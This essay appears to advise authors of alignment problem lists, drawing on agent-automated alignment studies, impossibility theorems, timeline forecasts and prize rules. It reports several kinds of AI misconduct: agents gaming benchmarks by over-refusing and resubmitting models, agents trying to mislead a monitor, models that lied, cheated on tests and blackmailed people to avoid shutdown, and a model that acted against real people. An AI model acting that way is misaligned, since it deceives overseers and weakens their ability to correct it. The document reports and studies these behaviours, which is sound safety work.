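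Another trial came closer to how a company would use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. The best data set had about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But in this trial the agent was working to improve the audit score, so the audit was no longer an independent check. The audit also covered only the ten failures.

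### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods. Each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the six human ideas averaged 20%.

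The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was lopsided in two ways. One was that the humans could not test their ideas and revise them. This was a severe handicap because the score was a geometric mean, so a method that helped a lot on two benchmarks but slightly hurt a third scored zero. An agent that got a zero could see which benchmark had caused it and fix the problem in the next attempt. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

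The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, which biases it upward. If 150 methods were equally good and chance varied their scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high on average. Results from the held-out benchmark and the audit are less affected by this kind of luck, so they are better evidence than the leaderboard.

The researchers therefore read the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods and people refine what the agents find. They also found that thirty runs that started from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction. This suggests that advice about methods adds little once there is a good score, but the comparison did not test who should choose the score.

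### Climbing a single benchmark

In the experiment that matters most for a list's author, reported in an appendix, Chen and colleagues gave one team of agents a single benchmark for prompt injection instead of three. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two other benchmarks for the same failure. The negative figure means that the model performed worse than before training.

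The researchers repeated the test on jailbreaks, with three teams of eight agents and a different benchmark for each team. The typical agent's best method closed 69% of the gap on one benchmark, 24% on another and 79% on the third. When the researchers then tried each team's winning method on three measures of refusal the team had not worked on, the average change was within 0.03 of zero on a scale from 0 to 1, so the agents had improved their benchmark scores with almost no effect on the underlying failure.

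One reason is that a model can look safer by refusing more. A model that refuses every request will never help with a harmful one, but it is useless. On one jailbreak benchmark, researchers rejected some methods because they made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Those methods had closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for the accepted methods. With the most extreme method, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

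Adding more measures does not automatically fix this. In another experiment, twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once in a model with 32 billion weights. The highest-scoring version reached 48 on the combined scale, but it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed every check scored 22. The rejected version was better on nine of the ten measures, so anyone looking only at those measures would have chosen it. The ten measures shared a flaw, like the ten safety tests that all miss the same dangerous model. A separate check for over-refusal exposed the flaw, and the researchers had added that check in advance because they expected this trick.

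Cheating was less of a problem than in April. The researchers confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In about a quarter, it built training data that imitated the format of a benchmark, and in a fifth, it tried to mislead the monitor about a plan that broke the rules. None of these attempts became the reported method for any failure. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that more determined ones might evade it.

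### Where the labour goes

Problem lists have always steered research by showing people which problems are worth their time. Whether a problem has a score now also determines whether AI agents can work on it. If it does, a team of agents can test 150 ideas in two days and discard the bad ones without anyone reading them; otherwise, a person has to judge every result. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour to run an agent, excluding the cost of training the models, and $150 an hour for a human researcher. Researchers will use this cheaper labour first on problems that have a score.

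Mathematics has the same imbalance, since an AI system can try to prove a statement in Lean and find out at once whether it has succeeded. But mathematicians who found one of Hilbert's problems badly posed could change the question, and several did. The agents in Anthropic's two studies could change their methods but not the score, so they would have kept optimizing a flawed score until the budget ran out. Whoever writes an alignment list therefore has more influence than Hilbert had over what people and machines will work on next, and others are less likely to correct a poor choice along the way.

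Wen and colleagues conclude, optimistically, that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations, and that people should now look for measures that agents can improve without overfitting. The single-benchmark experiments support this view, because whether a method generalised depended on the choice of benchmarks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, goes further in *Import AI 454*. He expects AI systems to improve their own performance on a growing set of tasks, and thinks the real question is when they will be able to propose good research directions themselves.

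*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared the decisions of human AI researchers with those of AI research agents given roughly the same background. The agents often did not reach the humans' key decisions. But the study measured the similarity of the decisions, not their quality, so an agent that chose differently may have chosen just as well.

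Critics see the same results as a reason for concern. Bowkis and colleagues point out that research on making AI more capable generally has targets that are easy to measure, so developers can quickly and repeatedly train a model, test it and adjust the training. Alignment researchers have to rely on proxies. If agents speed up work that has a score, they may speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, and within alignment they may speed up the parts that were already easiest. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, argues that experiments towards a known goal are the most obvious fit for today's AI systems, and classes deciding how to measure that goal as conceptual research.

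Chen and colleagues at Anthropic concede much of this. They write that without benchmarks their agents "have nothing to hill-climb against", and that some failures have no benchmark because they are too new or too rare. Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each test of a fix would take far longer than half an hour. The researchers expect alignment could improve more slowly than capability for this reason.

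The two sides agree that measurement is the hard part but differ over whether good measures are achievable. For several of the ten failures in the August study, they clearly were. It is harder to measure whether a system that behaves well would still do so if it had a real opportunity to do serious harm. A good measure of that would come close to solving the problem, so calling measurement a bottleneck makes the problem sound more tractable than anyone has shown it to be. Anthropic has proposed a way to get from problems with good measures to problems without them. If agents found a weak-to-strong method that worked across many domains, developers could use it to train agents to judge fuzzier research. Weak-to-strong supervision would then be an unusually valuable entry on a list, but the mixed results on coding and the null result in production mean that nobody has such a method yet.

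Based on these studies, an author who attaches a score to an entry should use several benchmarks from different sources, keep at least one of them secret, and arrange a separate audit that plays no part in choosing the winner. The entry should name the property that the score stands for, describe the easiest way to raise the score without improving that property, and include a check for that shortcut. If there is no credible score, it is better to leave the space blank, because a weak score will attract agents just as quickly as a good one. Funders can then see which problems still depend on human researchers.

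## What a negative answer settles

Researchers can also settle a problem by proving that it has no solution. In the 1900 address, Hilbert noted that mathematicians sometimes fail because they seek a solution "under insufficient hypotheses or in an incorrect sense". They must then prove that no such solution exists. He was convinced that every definite mathematical problem must end either in an answer or in a proof that it cannot be solved.

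One of his examples is the diagonal of a square. If its length were a fraction p/q of the side, where p and q are whole numbers with no common factor, then p² = 2q². That makes p² even, so p is even and equals 2r for some whole number r. Then q² = 2r², so q is even too. But p and q have no common factor, so no such fraction exists and there is no point in trying larger numbers.

Even in mathematics, work on a problem sometimes continues after a negative answer. Many set theorists still work on the continuum hypothesis, despite the proof that the usual axioms cannot settle it. Hilbert also knew that an impossibility can start new work. When nobody could build a perpetual motion machine, physicists asked how the forces of nature must be related if such a machine is impossible, which led them to the conservation of energy.

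In alignment, the best-known impossibility proofs are about methods that would work for every system. A developer needs a method that works for one.

### From the halting problem to harm

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) considers whether a program could check any other program for harm before it runs. It builds on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input.

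Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can always correctly determine whether a given program will halt. If such a checker existed, someone could use it to write a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and runs the checker to find out whether that program would halt if given its own text. Contrary then runs forever if the checker outputs yes, and halts if it outputs no. When Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever the checker predicts, so the checker is wrong.

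Alfonseca and colleagues showed that a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose there is a harm checker that takes any program and input, always finishes, and correctly answers whether running the program would harm people.
2. Choose any program T and input I.
3. Write a new program that runs T on I in isolation, where it can't affect anything, and then does something harmful.
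4. The new program gets to the harmful step only if T halts. It is therefore harmful if T halts on I, and harmless if T runs forever.
5. Give the new program to the harm checker without running it. The answer reveals whether T halts.
6. No program can do this for every T and I, so the harm checker can't exist.

The proof is sound, but it sets a very high standard for the checker in step 1, which must answer yes or no for every program and always be right. A more cautious checker could approve only the programs it can prove harmless and block the rest. It would block some harmless programs, but it would never approve a harmful one. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this kind of checker by definition, because they count a machine as containable only if the control strategy also lets it act whenever there is no reason to expect harm.

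The proof also requires that programs can run for any length of time. If every program had to stop within an hour, a checker could run T in isolation for an hour and see whether it halted.

### What the other hardness results assume

Großmann's second claim is that even if people fix a target for alignment, nobody can reliably build or certify a system that meets it across open-ended deployment conditions. He supports this partly with theorems about how hard it is to check AI systems:

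- Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that checking even simple properties of a neural network is NP-complete. A method that was fast for every network would therefore prove P = NP. The result applies to networks that use ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and it concerns the worst case.
- Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, studied a simplified transformer in which each position takes information from only one other position. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input at all can require an exponential amount of memory. This too is a worst case, and the input can be of any length.
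- Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, considered properties that must hold on every possible input. Checking them is NP-hard for feedforward networks, in which information passes through once from input to output, and undecidable for architectures that can run any program.

In the hardest cases that Bergsträßer and colleagues constructed, even the shortest accepted input is doubly exponentially long, but a deployed language model can only take inputs up to a fixed length. Agarwal points out that the undecidability result does not apply to such models, because they have fixed limits and finite precision. The NP-hardness result still applies to them.

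Agarwal also argues that no finite set of tests can certify behaviour on every input. In the paper's example, a program outputs 1 for inputs above a threshold and 0 otherwise, and it counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. A program with a threshold of 0.04 is aligned and one with a threshold of 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between those numbers, so tests outside that range can't distinguish them. Someone who reads the code can see the threshold, however, so the argument limits what people can learn from a system's answers and leaves open what they could learn from its weights.

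Großmann cites a similar result about filters. Sarah Ball and colleagues constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Their result shows that such models exist, but not that every useful model is like them.

Much of the other evidence for his second claim comes from experiments. In one, classifiers meant to catch prompt injections did little better than chance against attacks that manipulate context. Such findings are more useful than the theorems for judging the tools developers have now, but a better tool could overturn them.

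### From "no general procedure" to "unsolvable"

Some writers go much further than the theorems allow. In *The Alignment Trap* (2025), Yao presents five mathematical barriers and claims that each one alone shows alignment is impossible. Großmann is more careful and accepts that worst-case results don't make every restricted system hard to check.

The stronger conclusion does not account for developers choosing what to build. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) defines a universal alignment verifier as an algorithm that gives the right verdict on any program, but deploying one program doesn't require judging arbitrary ones. A reader commenting on *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite*, a LessWrong post about proving alignment impossible, argued that we need only one aligned AI system, so a proof would have to show that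 nobody can verify any aligned system. The reader knew of no such result.

A very small neural network shows how a proof can cover infinitely many inputs. It takes a number x and computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). If x is zero or positive, this is x − 0 = x. If x is negative, it is 0 − (−x) = x. These two cases prove that the output always equals the input.

Each additional ReLU can double the number of cases. With 300 of them there could be 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many for any computer to check one by one. Katz and colleagues nevertheless checked networks of that size. Their program, Reluplex, considers a ReLU's two cases separately only when simpler adjustments fail, and it can often rule out one of the cases early.

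Katz and colleagues tried their checking program on 45 prototype networks for steering unmanned aircraft away from collisions. Earlier researchers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests could not rule out a bad input. Katz and colleagues ran 171 checks, each of one property on one network. The property held in 130 cases and failed in 36, and the program ran out of time in 5.

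Of the 36 failures, 35 involved a single property, which required that the network never rate "clear of conflict" as the worst advice when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The researchers later decided that this behaviour was acceptable, so the property was at fault. Their program also used rounded arithmetic, so its proofs were not strictly guaranteed to be correct.

*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the method to convolutional networks, a type widely used for images. Today's language models are vastly larger than the aircraft networks, but developers can sometimes prove something about a large model's surroundings instead. Suppose a model controls a heater through a short program. The program waits one second for the model to propose a power x in kilowatts, uses 0 if no number arrives, and sets the heater to

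max(0, min(x, 5))

The heater's power then always stays between 0 and 5 kilowatts, whatever the model computes. Alfonseca and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out proving this, because the proof doesn't require anyone to predict the model. But the guarantee covers only the heater, so if the model can also send emails, it doesn't limit what the model writes.

### Open-ended deployment

Großmann's reply is strongest here. People want AI systems that work in situations nobody has listed in advance, and a general guarantee has to cover the rare and difficult ones. Even a failure rate of one in a million would mean 1,000 failures in a billion uses.

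It can also be hard to specify which outputs are harmful. Großmann imagines a model that is told to build a secure chat application but not to attack software. It finds an unknown flaw in a widely used cryptographic library and writes unusual code to avoid it. The model has followed its instructions, but the workaround may show an attacker where the flaw is.

One response is a proposal called Guaranteed Safe AI, which combines a formal safety specification with a mathematical model of the world and a program that checks the AI system against both. Großmann replies that such a guarantee is only as good as the specification and the world model, and that an accurate model of an open, changing environment is a lot to assume.

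Restrictions on simple parts can also disappear when developers connect them. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that a network only four units wide can imitate any computer program if it runs repeatedly on its own output. The construction stores the program's memory in the digits of a number, so it needs more precision than real hardware has. Even so, a result that holds for a single step of an AI agent may not hold for thousands of steps.

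Alfonseca and colleagues make a related objection. Engineers formally verify restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, but a superintelligence working on epidemics or poverty would have the state of the world as its input. They acknowledge that people run billions of ordinary programs without formal guarantees and are confident, for practical purposes, that these won't start a nuclear war. They doubt this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence.

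Großmann makes a good case that nobody can now give a general guarantee for an AI system that does open-ended work. That conclusion is important, but it does not show that alignment is unsolvable. Developers can give up some usefulness for stronger proofs, or accept a small risk, and none of these theorems establishes how good a compromise they could reach. Even *AGI ruin a list of lethalities*, by the prominent pessimist Eliezer Yudkowsky, does not claim that alignment is impossible in principle. Yudkowsky worries that people will not solve it in time and on the first critical try.

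### What to write down before the answer arrives

The Alignment Project, a research programme of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), asks for negative results. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* includes the question of when methods for overseeing stronger AI systems are "provably impossible". In it, AISI also asks for problems where such a method provably can't guarantee safety, and specifies that they should correspond to problems people want solved in deployment. That condition helps exclude theorems about systems nobody would build.

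One entry concerns prover-estimator debate, in which one AI model makes claims and another estimates how likely they are to be true. The existing proof that a good estimator exists uses an exponential-time algorithm. AISI suspects this is unavoidable and asks researchers to "prove the claim, or find a counterexample". It also asks which natural assumptions would allow a faster algorithm, so work would remain even if the suspicion is correct.

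AISI's *Learning Theory* has an even clearer fallback. The things people care about, such as suffering, are often not directly visible to an AI system. AISI asks under what conditions a system could learn the true value of each state of the world from the evidence it can get and, if it can't, whether it could at least learn upper and lower bounds tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions. For example, a system might be unable to tell whether an action's value is 3 or 8, but still know that it isn't −1,000.

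Other entries could state in advance what different negative results would mean:

| What someone proves | What it settles | What happens to the entry |
|---|---|---|
| No method works for every possible program | Nothing about a particular system | Researchers continue with a narrower class of systems |
| One method fails on the systems developers use, with inputs those systems will really meet | The usefulness of that method for those systems | Researchers try other methods, or other kinds of system |
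| No method meets the agreed error rate for any system capable of doing the job | The problem as stated | The search ends, and developers follow the fallback |

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) gives an example of a negative result that redirects the search. When the range of possible situations is large and samples are limited, reward hacking is inevitable somewhere, because the samples include too few of the rare, very harmful situations. Nayebi concludes that overseers should concentrate on the situations that matter most for safety instead of spreading their effort evenly.

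If the answer to a problem is negative, the fallback should be something developers can do. For example, AISI's list has an entry on backdoors, which are hidden changes that make a model behave differently when its input contains a particular trigger. If someone proved that no efficient method can find such triggers in the kind of model developers use, researchers could stop inspecting finished models for them and work on protecting the training process instead. In the meantime, developers could refuse to give a model access to critical systems unless they know who trained it and on what data.

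Agreeing on the assumptions beforehand would also be worthwhile. The post about proving alignment impossible suggested a prize of perhaps $10 million for a proof, hoping that one would make regulation much easier to achieve. A commenter predicted that a company's chief executive would answer that the proof's assumptions didn't apply to the company's system. That answer would be harder to give if the company had confirmed, when the list came out, that the assumptions described what it was building.

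## Choosing problems when there is a deadline

A proof is as true in 2026 as it would have been in 1900. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859 and Alpöge proved it 167 years later, but the wait did not make the answer less valuable. In the meantime, mathematicians could use the hypothesis by proving theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true".

A developer who deploys an AI system before anyone has shown it to be safe is also relying on an unproved hypothesis. If the hypothesis is false, the system may do irreversible harm before anyone finds a method that would have prevented it. Even a method found just before deployment may be too late, because developers need time to test it and build it into training. A method found after release can still help with the next system, provided people have survived the earlier failure.

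### Where the deadline comes from

Researchers infer the deadline from forecasts of when AI systems will be able to do irreversible harm. Many researchers watch for the automation of AI research, because AI systems could then build successors faster than people could check them.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts by members of the AI Futures Project. They all think that, unless developers deliberately slow down, AI will probably reach a milestone in 2027 that is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI systems able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

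Others give somewhat later dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 is below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, assuming no slowdown. He also reports that Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants developers to pause. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* collected AI company leaders' dates for fully automated AI research, which ranged from mid-2027 to 2035.

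The biggest reason for the AI Futures Project's new forecast was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

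The estimate depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.4 when models from other developers are included. It is also unclear how far the result applies to work without clear answers. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

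Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the overall pace of progress has doubled, AI must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms, so if only the algorithms are improving faster, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times as much labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra's final, very uncertain guess is that AI has sped up labour tenfold. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

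Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is less sure about the compounding. He now expects AI research to be automated much sooner than before, but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit what follows.

These dates move a lot. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, in which superintelligence arrives in 2027. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI systems that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the group's forecasts had hardly changed, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The move to 2027 came less than three months later. Even the group's most aggressive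 model had assigned less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one the group inferred from METR's report.

A list's author should therefore tie an entry's deadline to an event rather than a year. A deadline such as "before any developer lets AI systems run research that no person reads" will still make sense if the forecasts change again.

### OpenAI's four years

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, with the goal of solving alignment for superintelligent AI within four years. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Leike discussed the plan in episode 24 of the podcast AXRP (2023). The team would first build a trustworthy AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. Leike told 80,000 Hours that year that the approach was "pretty likely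 going to work".

Leike and Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the Superalignment team. Arb Research found several other safety teams at OpenAI in 2025 but "no named successor to Superalignment".

The team lasted less than a year, so its closure is not good evidence that the goal was out of reach, but it does show that a public deadline doesn't oblige a company to keep funding the work. The deadline still looks fairly good as a forecast, since the four years end in July 2027, the middle of the year in which Lifland and colleagues expect AI systems to take over AI research.

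Some of the team's work also outlasted it. The team had developed weak-to-strong supervision as a test problem, along with the score that Anthropic's agents were trying to raise in April 2026. Leike moved to Anthropic and is still working towards an automated alignment researcher. Other people could continue the team's work because it had published a smaller problem with results of its own.

### Two problems and one team

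The effect of a deadline is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose a funder has one team and two problems. Solving problem A is worth 10, and the team has a 5% chance of doing so each year. Solving problem B is worth only 3, but the chance is 40% a year. The expected values after n years are:

A: 10 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

B: 3 × (1 − 0.6ⁿ)

| Years until the deadline | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
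|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 7 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 6.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 9.2 | 3.0 |

B is better for deadlines of up to six years, and A is better for deadlines of seven years or more. Hilbert could recommend problems like A because mathematicians had no deadline. A list with a 2050 horizon, such as AI2050's, can also include many such problems, but someone who needs answers by 2029 should prefer B.

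This assumes that the team commits to one problem. If it can switch, it should start with B whatever the deadline, because a year on B yields 1.2 on average and a year on A only 0.5. With 20 years, starting with B and moving to A once B is solved gives an expected total of 8.9, compared with 8.2 for the opposite order. But researchers can't always switch easily, since someone who spends five years learning the mathematics for A may be of little use on B.

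### Changing the assumptions

**An unknown deadline.** Suppose the deadline is either 3 or 20 years away. A beats B by 3.4 if the deadline is 20 years away, while B beats A by only 0.9 if it is 3 years away. The funder should therefore choose A unless the chance of the short deadline is above 79%, so even someone who thinks the deadline is probably close can have good reason to fund slow work.

A funder with several teams can support both kinds of problem. Mowshowitz gives similar advice about plans in general. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than a possible 2027 deadline would allow, or if it has no fallback for a later deadline.

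**Partial results.** Work on A may produce something useful before anyone solves it, as Kummer's work on Fermat's claim did. Suppose there is also a 30% chance each year of a partial result, which adds 2 to the value and can happen only once. After three years, the expected value of A rises from 1.4 to 2.7, more than that of B. A now overtakes B between the first and second years. An author who wants people to work on a hard problem despite a deadline should therefore describe the partial results that would be useful on their own.

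AI systems may speed up alignment research, but they may also bring the deadline closer. Suppose the deadline is 12 years away and AI progress then doubles in speed, leaving only 6 years. If alignment research also doubles in speed, the team can still do 12 years' worth of work, and A is the better choice by 4.6 to 3.0. If it doesn't speed up at all, the team can do only 6 years' worth, and B is better.

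A funder therefore can't choose a problem from METR's estimate of a doubling alone. The funder also needs to know how much AI has sped up work on each problem, and AI will probably have helped most with problems that have a clear score.

**Work that moves the deadline.** Suppose ten teams are each working on a different problem like A, with 3 years left. An eleventh team has a 25% chance of arranging an agreement among developers that would extend this to 20 years. An extension would raise each research team's expected value by 5, so the attempt is worth about 12.5. That is more than the value of solving any one of the problems, but it depends on the other teams using the extra time. The same arithmetic lowers the value of alignment work that speeds up AI development by making systems more useful.

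Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. In *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, one alignment researcher guesses that the field has done 10–20% of the work and is very unlikely to finish in time. The researcher proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, gaining some extra time.

### Tasks that are unsafe to verify

In all these versions of the model, people can tell when they have solved a problem. Charlie Griffin doubts that this holds for some of the most important alignment tasks. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for colleagues on the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, Griffin describes these tasks as "unsafe to verify". With most tasks, people can try something, see what happens and adjust. But the most direct test is often the most dangerous. Giving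 a drug to patients is more informative than testing it in a dish, but patients may die if it fails.

Research on making AI systems more capable can be tested at many levels of risk. Griffin's example is training an AI system to make money. A developer could reward it for the value of a pretend trading account, then of a real one, and finally of a whole company. Each test is more direct and riskier than the one before, but even the last is usually survivable. The answer to a vague question, such as whether a research idea is any good, eventually shows up in benchmark scores.

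Alignment research may have no such middle ground. The direct way to test whether a superintelligent system is aligned is to release it and see whether there is a catastrophe. The safe alternative is to have people judge the research, which rewards it for looking good. Griffin worries that an early AI researcher could produce a convincing alignment method whose flaw nobody could find without building the system it was meant to make safe.

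An unnoticed error can be worse than no result, because developers who wrongly believe they have solved an alignment problem may deploy a system they would otherwise have held back. Funders should therefore include the time needed to find errors when they estimate how long a problem will take.

Griffin's note describes what may be missing but does not show that safe and informative tests are impossible. One reader replied that alignment without a measurable goal is hard for human researchers too. The reader also pointed out that AI progress has so far been rapid but continuous, with smaller gaps between models as releases become more frequent. If that continues, developers may be able to learn from each model before they build a much more capable one.

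### The case that alignment looks solvable

Leike thinks they already are. In *Alignment is not solved*, an essay from January, Leike (2026) describes becoming nervous in early 2025, when developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. The resulting models cheated on programming tests and lied, and most would blackmail people in experiments to avoid being shut down. He wrote an internal memo at Anthropic about the danger, but now says the memo "didn't age well".

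Leike's main evidence comes from automated audits like the ones Chen and colleagues ran with Petri. In these audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved. Leike calls the audits very imperfect but says that other tests and users' experience agree with their results.

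Simple fixes worked surprisingly well. Anthropic's researchers added training data to reduce blackmail and similar behaviour, and from Sonnet 4.5 onwards the rate in their tests fell to essentially zero. To check whether Opus 4.5 behaved well only because it recognised the tests, they removed training data that had made it more aware of being tested. The model became less aware and also less misaligned.

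Leike's goal is still the one from 2023, an AI system that is as good as people at alignment research and that people can trust to do it. This is a smaller goal than aligning a superintelligence, which he does not claim anyone can do. Humans could read such a system's work because it would be in their own field. He expects the system to emerge through small improvements to existing models, which would let developers improve their safeguards along the way.

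Some other researchers have become much less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a job in AI safety because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks alignment is easier than expected because developers can make many mistakes and learn from them. In his view, no single new model will gain a decisive advantage, because models take so much capital to build and progress has been so smooth.

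David Dalrymple (davidad), whose list the Shallow Review adapted, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. He had found current models better aligned than he expected, and he is optimistic about using weaker AI systems to oversee stronger ones.

Models also learn a lot about human values from their training text, which makes it easier to explain to them what people want. In 2019, leading AI researchers were still debating whether a machine could ever understand those values.

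### What the disagreement depends on

Whether developers can try again after a failure affects the risk enough to explain much of the difference between optimists and pessimists. Suppose each safety method has a 60% chance of working. If developers can survive failures and make three independent attempts, the chance that all three fail is 0.4³, or 6.4%. If the first failure is final, the risk is 40%. Two researchers could agree about the quality of the methods and still differ by as much as Dalrymple's old and new estimates.

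They would need to disagree about whether failures will remain visible and survivable. The optimists concede a lot on this point. Leike describes current work as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still understand what the models produce. He regards the harder problem as unsolved, admits that his team made little progress on fuzzy tasks in 2025, and warns that automated research could leave little time. Hubinger, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, likewise considers most current models fairly well aligned. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability.

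The two sides therefore weigh the same record differently. If methods that work on today's models will also work on superhuman ones, the improvements of 2025 are strong evidence that alignment is solvable. If those methods stop working once people can no longer follow what a model is doing, the improvements show only that developers can manage the easier case.

The record since January is mixed. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people, although Anthropic's tests had found low rates of bad behaviour. But people survived that failure and studied it, which is how Garriga-Alonso expects progress to happen. Newer models did better in the replays, though perhaps partly because they recognised the test.

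METR's finding also weakens the optimists' case, though how much depends on what has sped up. If developers release models twice as often, each step in capability may be as small as before, but researchers have half as long to study each model. If developers release models at the same intervals as before, each model may be a larger jump from the last. Either way, developers have less opportunity to correct mistakes unless alignment research speeds up as well.

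Researchers could learn more by taking a method that removed a bad behaviour from one model, predicting how well it would work on several later and more capable models, and then applying it to them unchanged. If such methods kept working, Leike's plan would look safer. If they often failed as capability increased, funders would have reason to move money towards methods that don't depend on trial and error, or towards delaying the deadline. These tests couldn't include a superhuman model, but they would take months rather than decades, which makes them a good example of problem B.

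## Prizes, judges and the risks of publishing a list

A funder who has chosen a problem still has to decide what would earn the money and who will judge. The Clay Mathematics Institute has detailed rules for this, though it has made only one award so far.

### How the Clay institute decides

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which the institute's board approved in 2018, describes four steps:

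1. The solver publishes a complete solution in a refereed mathematics journal of worldwide repute, or in another outlet that the institute approves. The institute doesn't accept solutions sent to it directly.
2. At least two years pass, during which other mathematicians examine the solution.
3. The solution gains general acceptance among mathematicians worldwide. The institute can judge this from independent articles, conferences and other awards.
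4. If the institute thinks the solution deserves detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, at least two of them experts in the area. It then decides with the help of their report.

The Clay Mathematics Institute doesn't explain its decisions to solvers, and it normally keeps the records private for fifty years. For five of its seven prize problems, a counterexample wins the full prize only if it effectively resolves the problem. If the problem survives in a reworded form, whoever found the counterexample may get a small award from other funds. This would be a good way to treat loopholes, but it doesn't cover the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the institute follows its standard process for an answer in either direction.

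Grigori Perelman put his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002, and the Clay Mathematics Institute awarded him the prize in 2010 (Naru News, *What are the Millennium Prize Problems?*, 2026). He turned it down, objecting that the institute had not also honoured Richard Hamilton, whose work he considered important to the proof (Daily Baltic, *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed*, 2026). Under the current rules, the institute pays special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, and it can include their author in the award. It may have to consider this for Navier–Stokes, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa developed the forced approach before OpenAI's agents used it.

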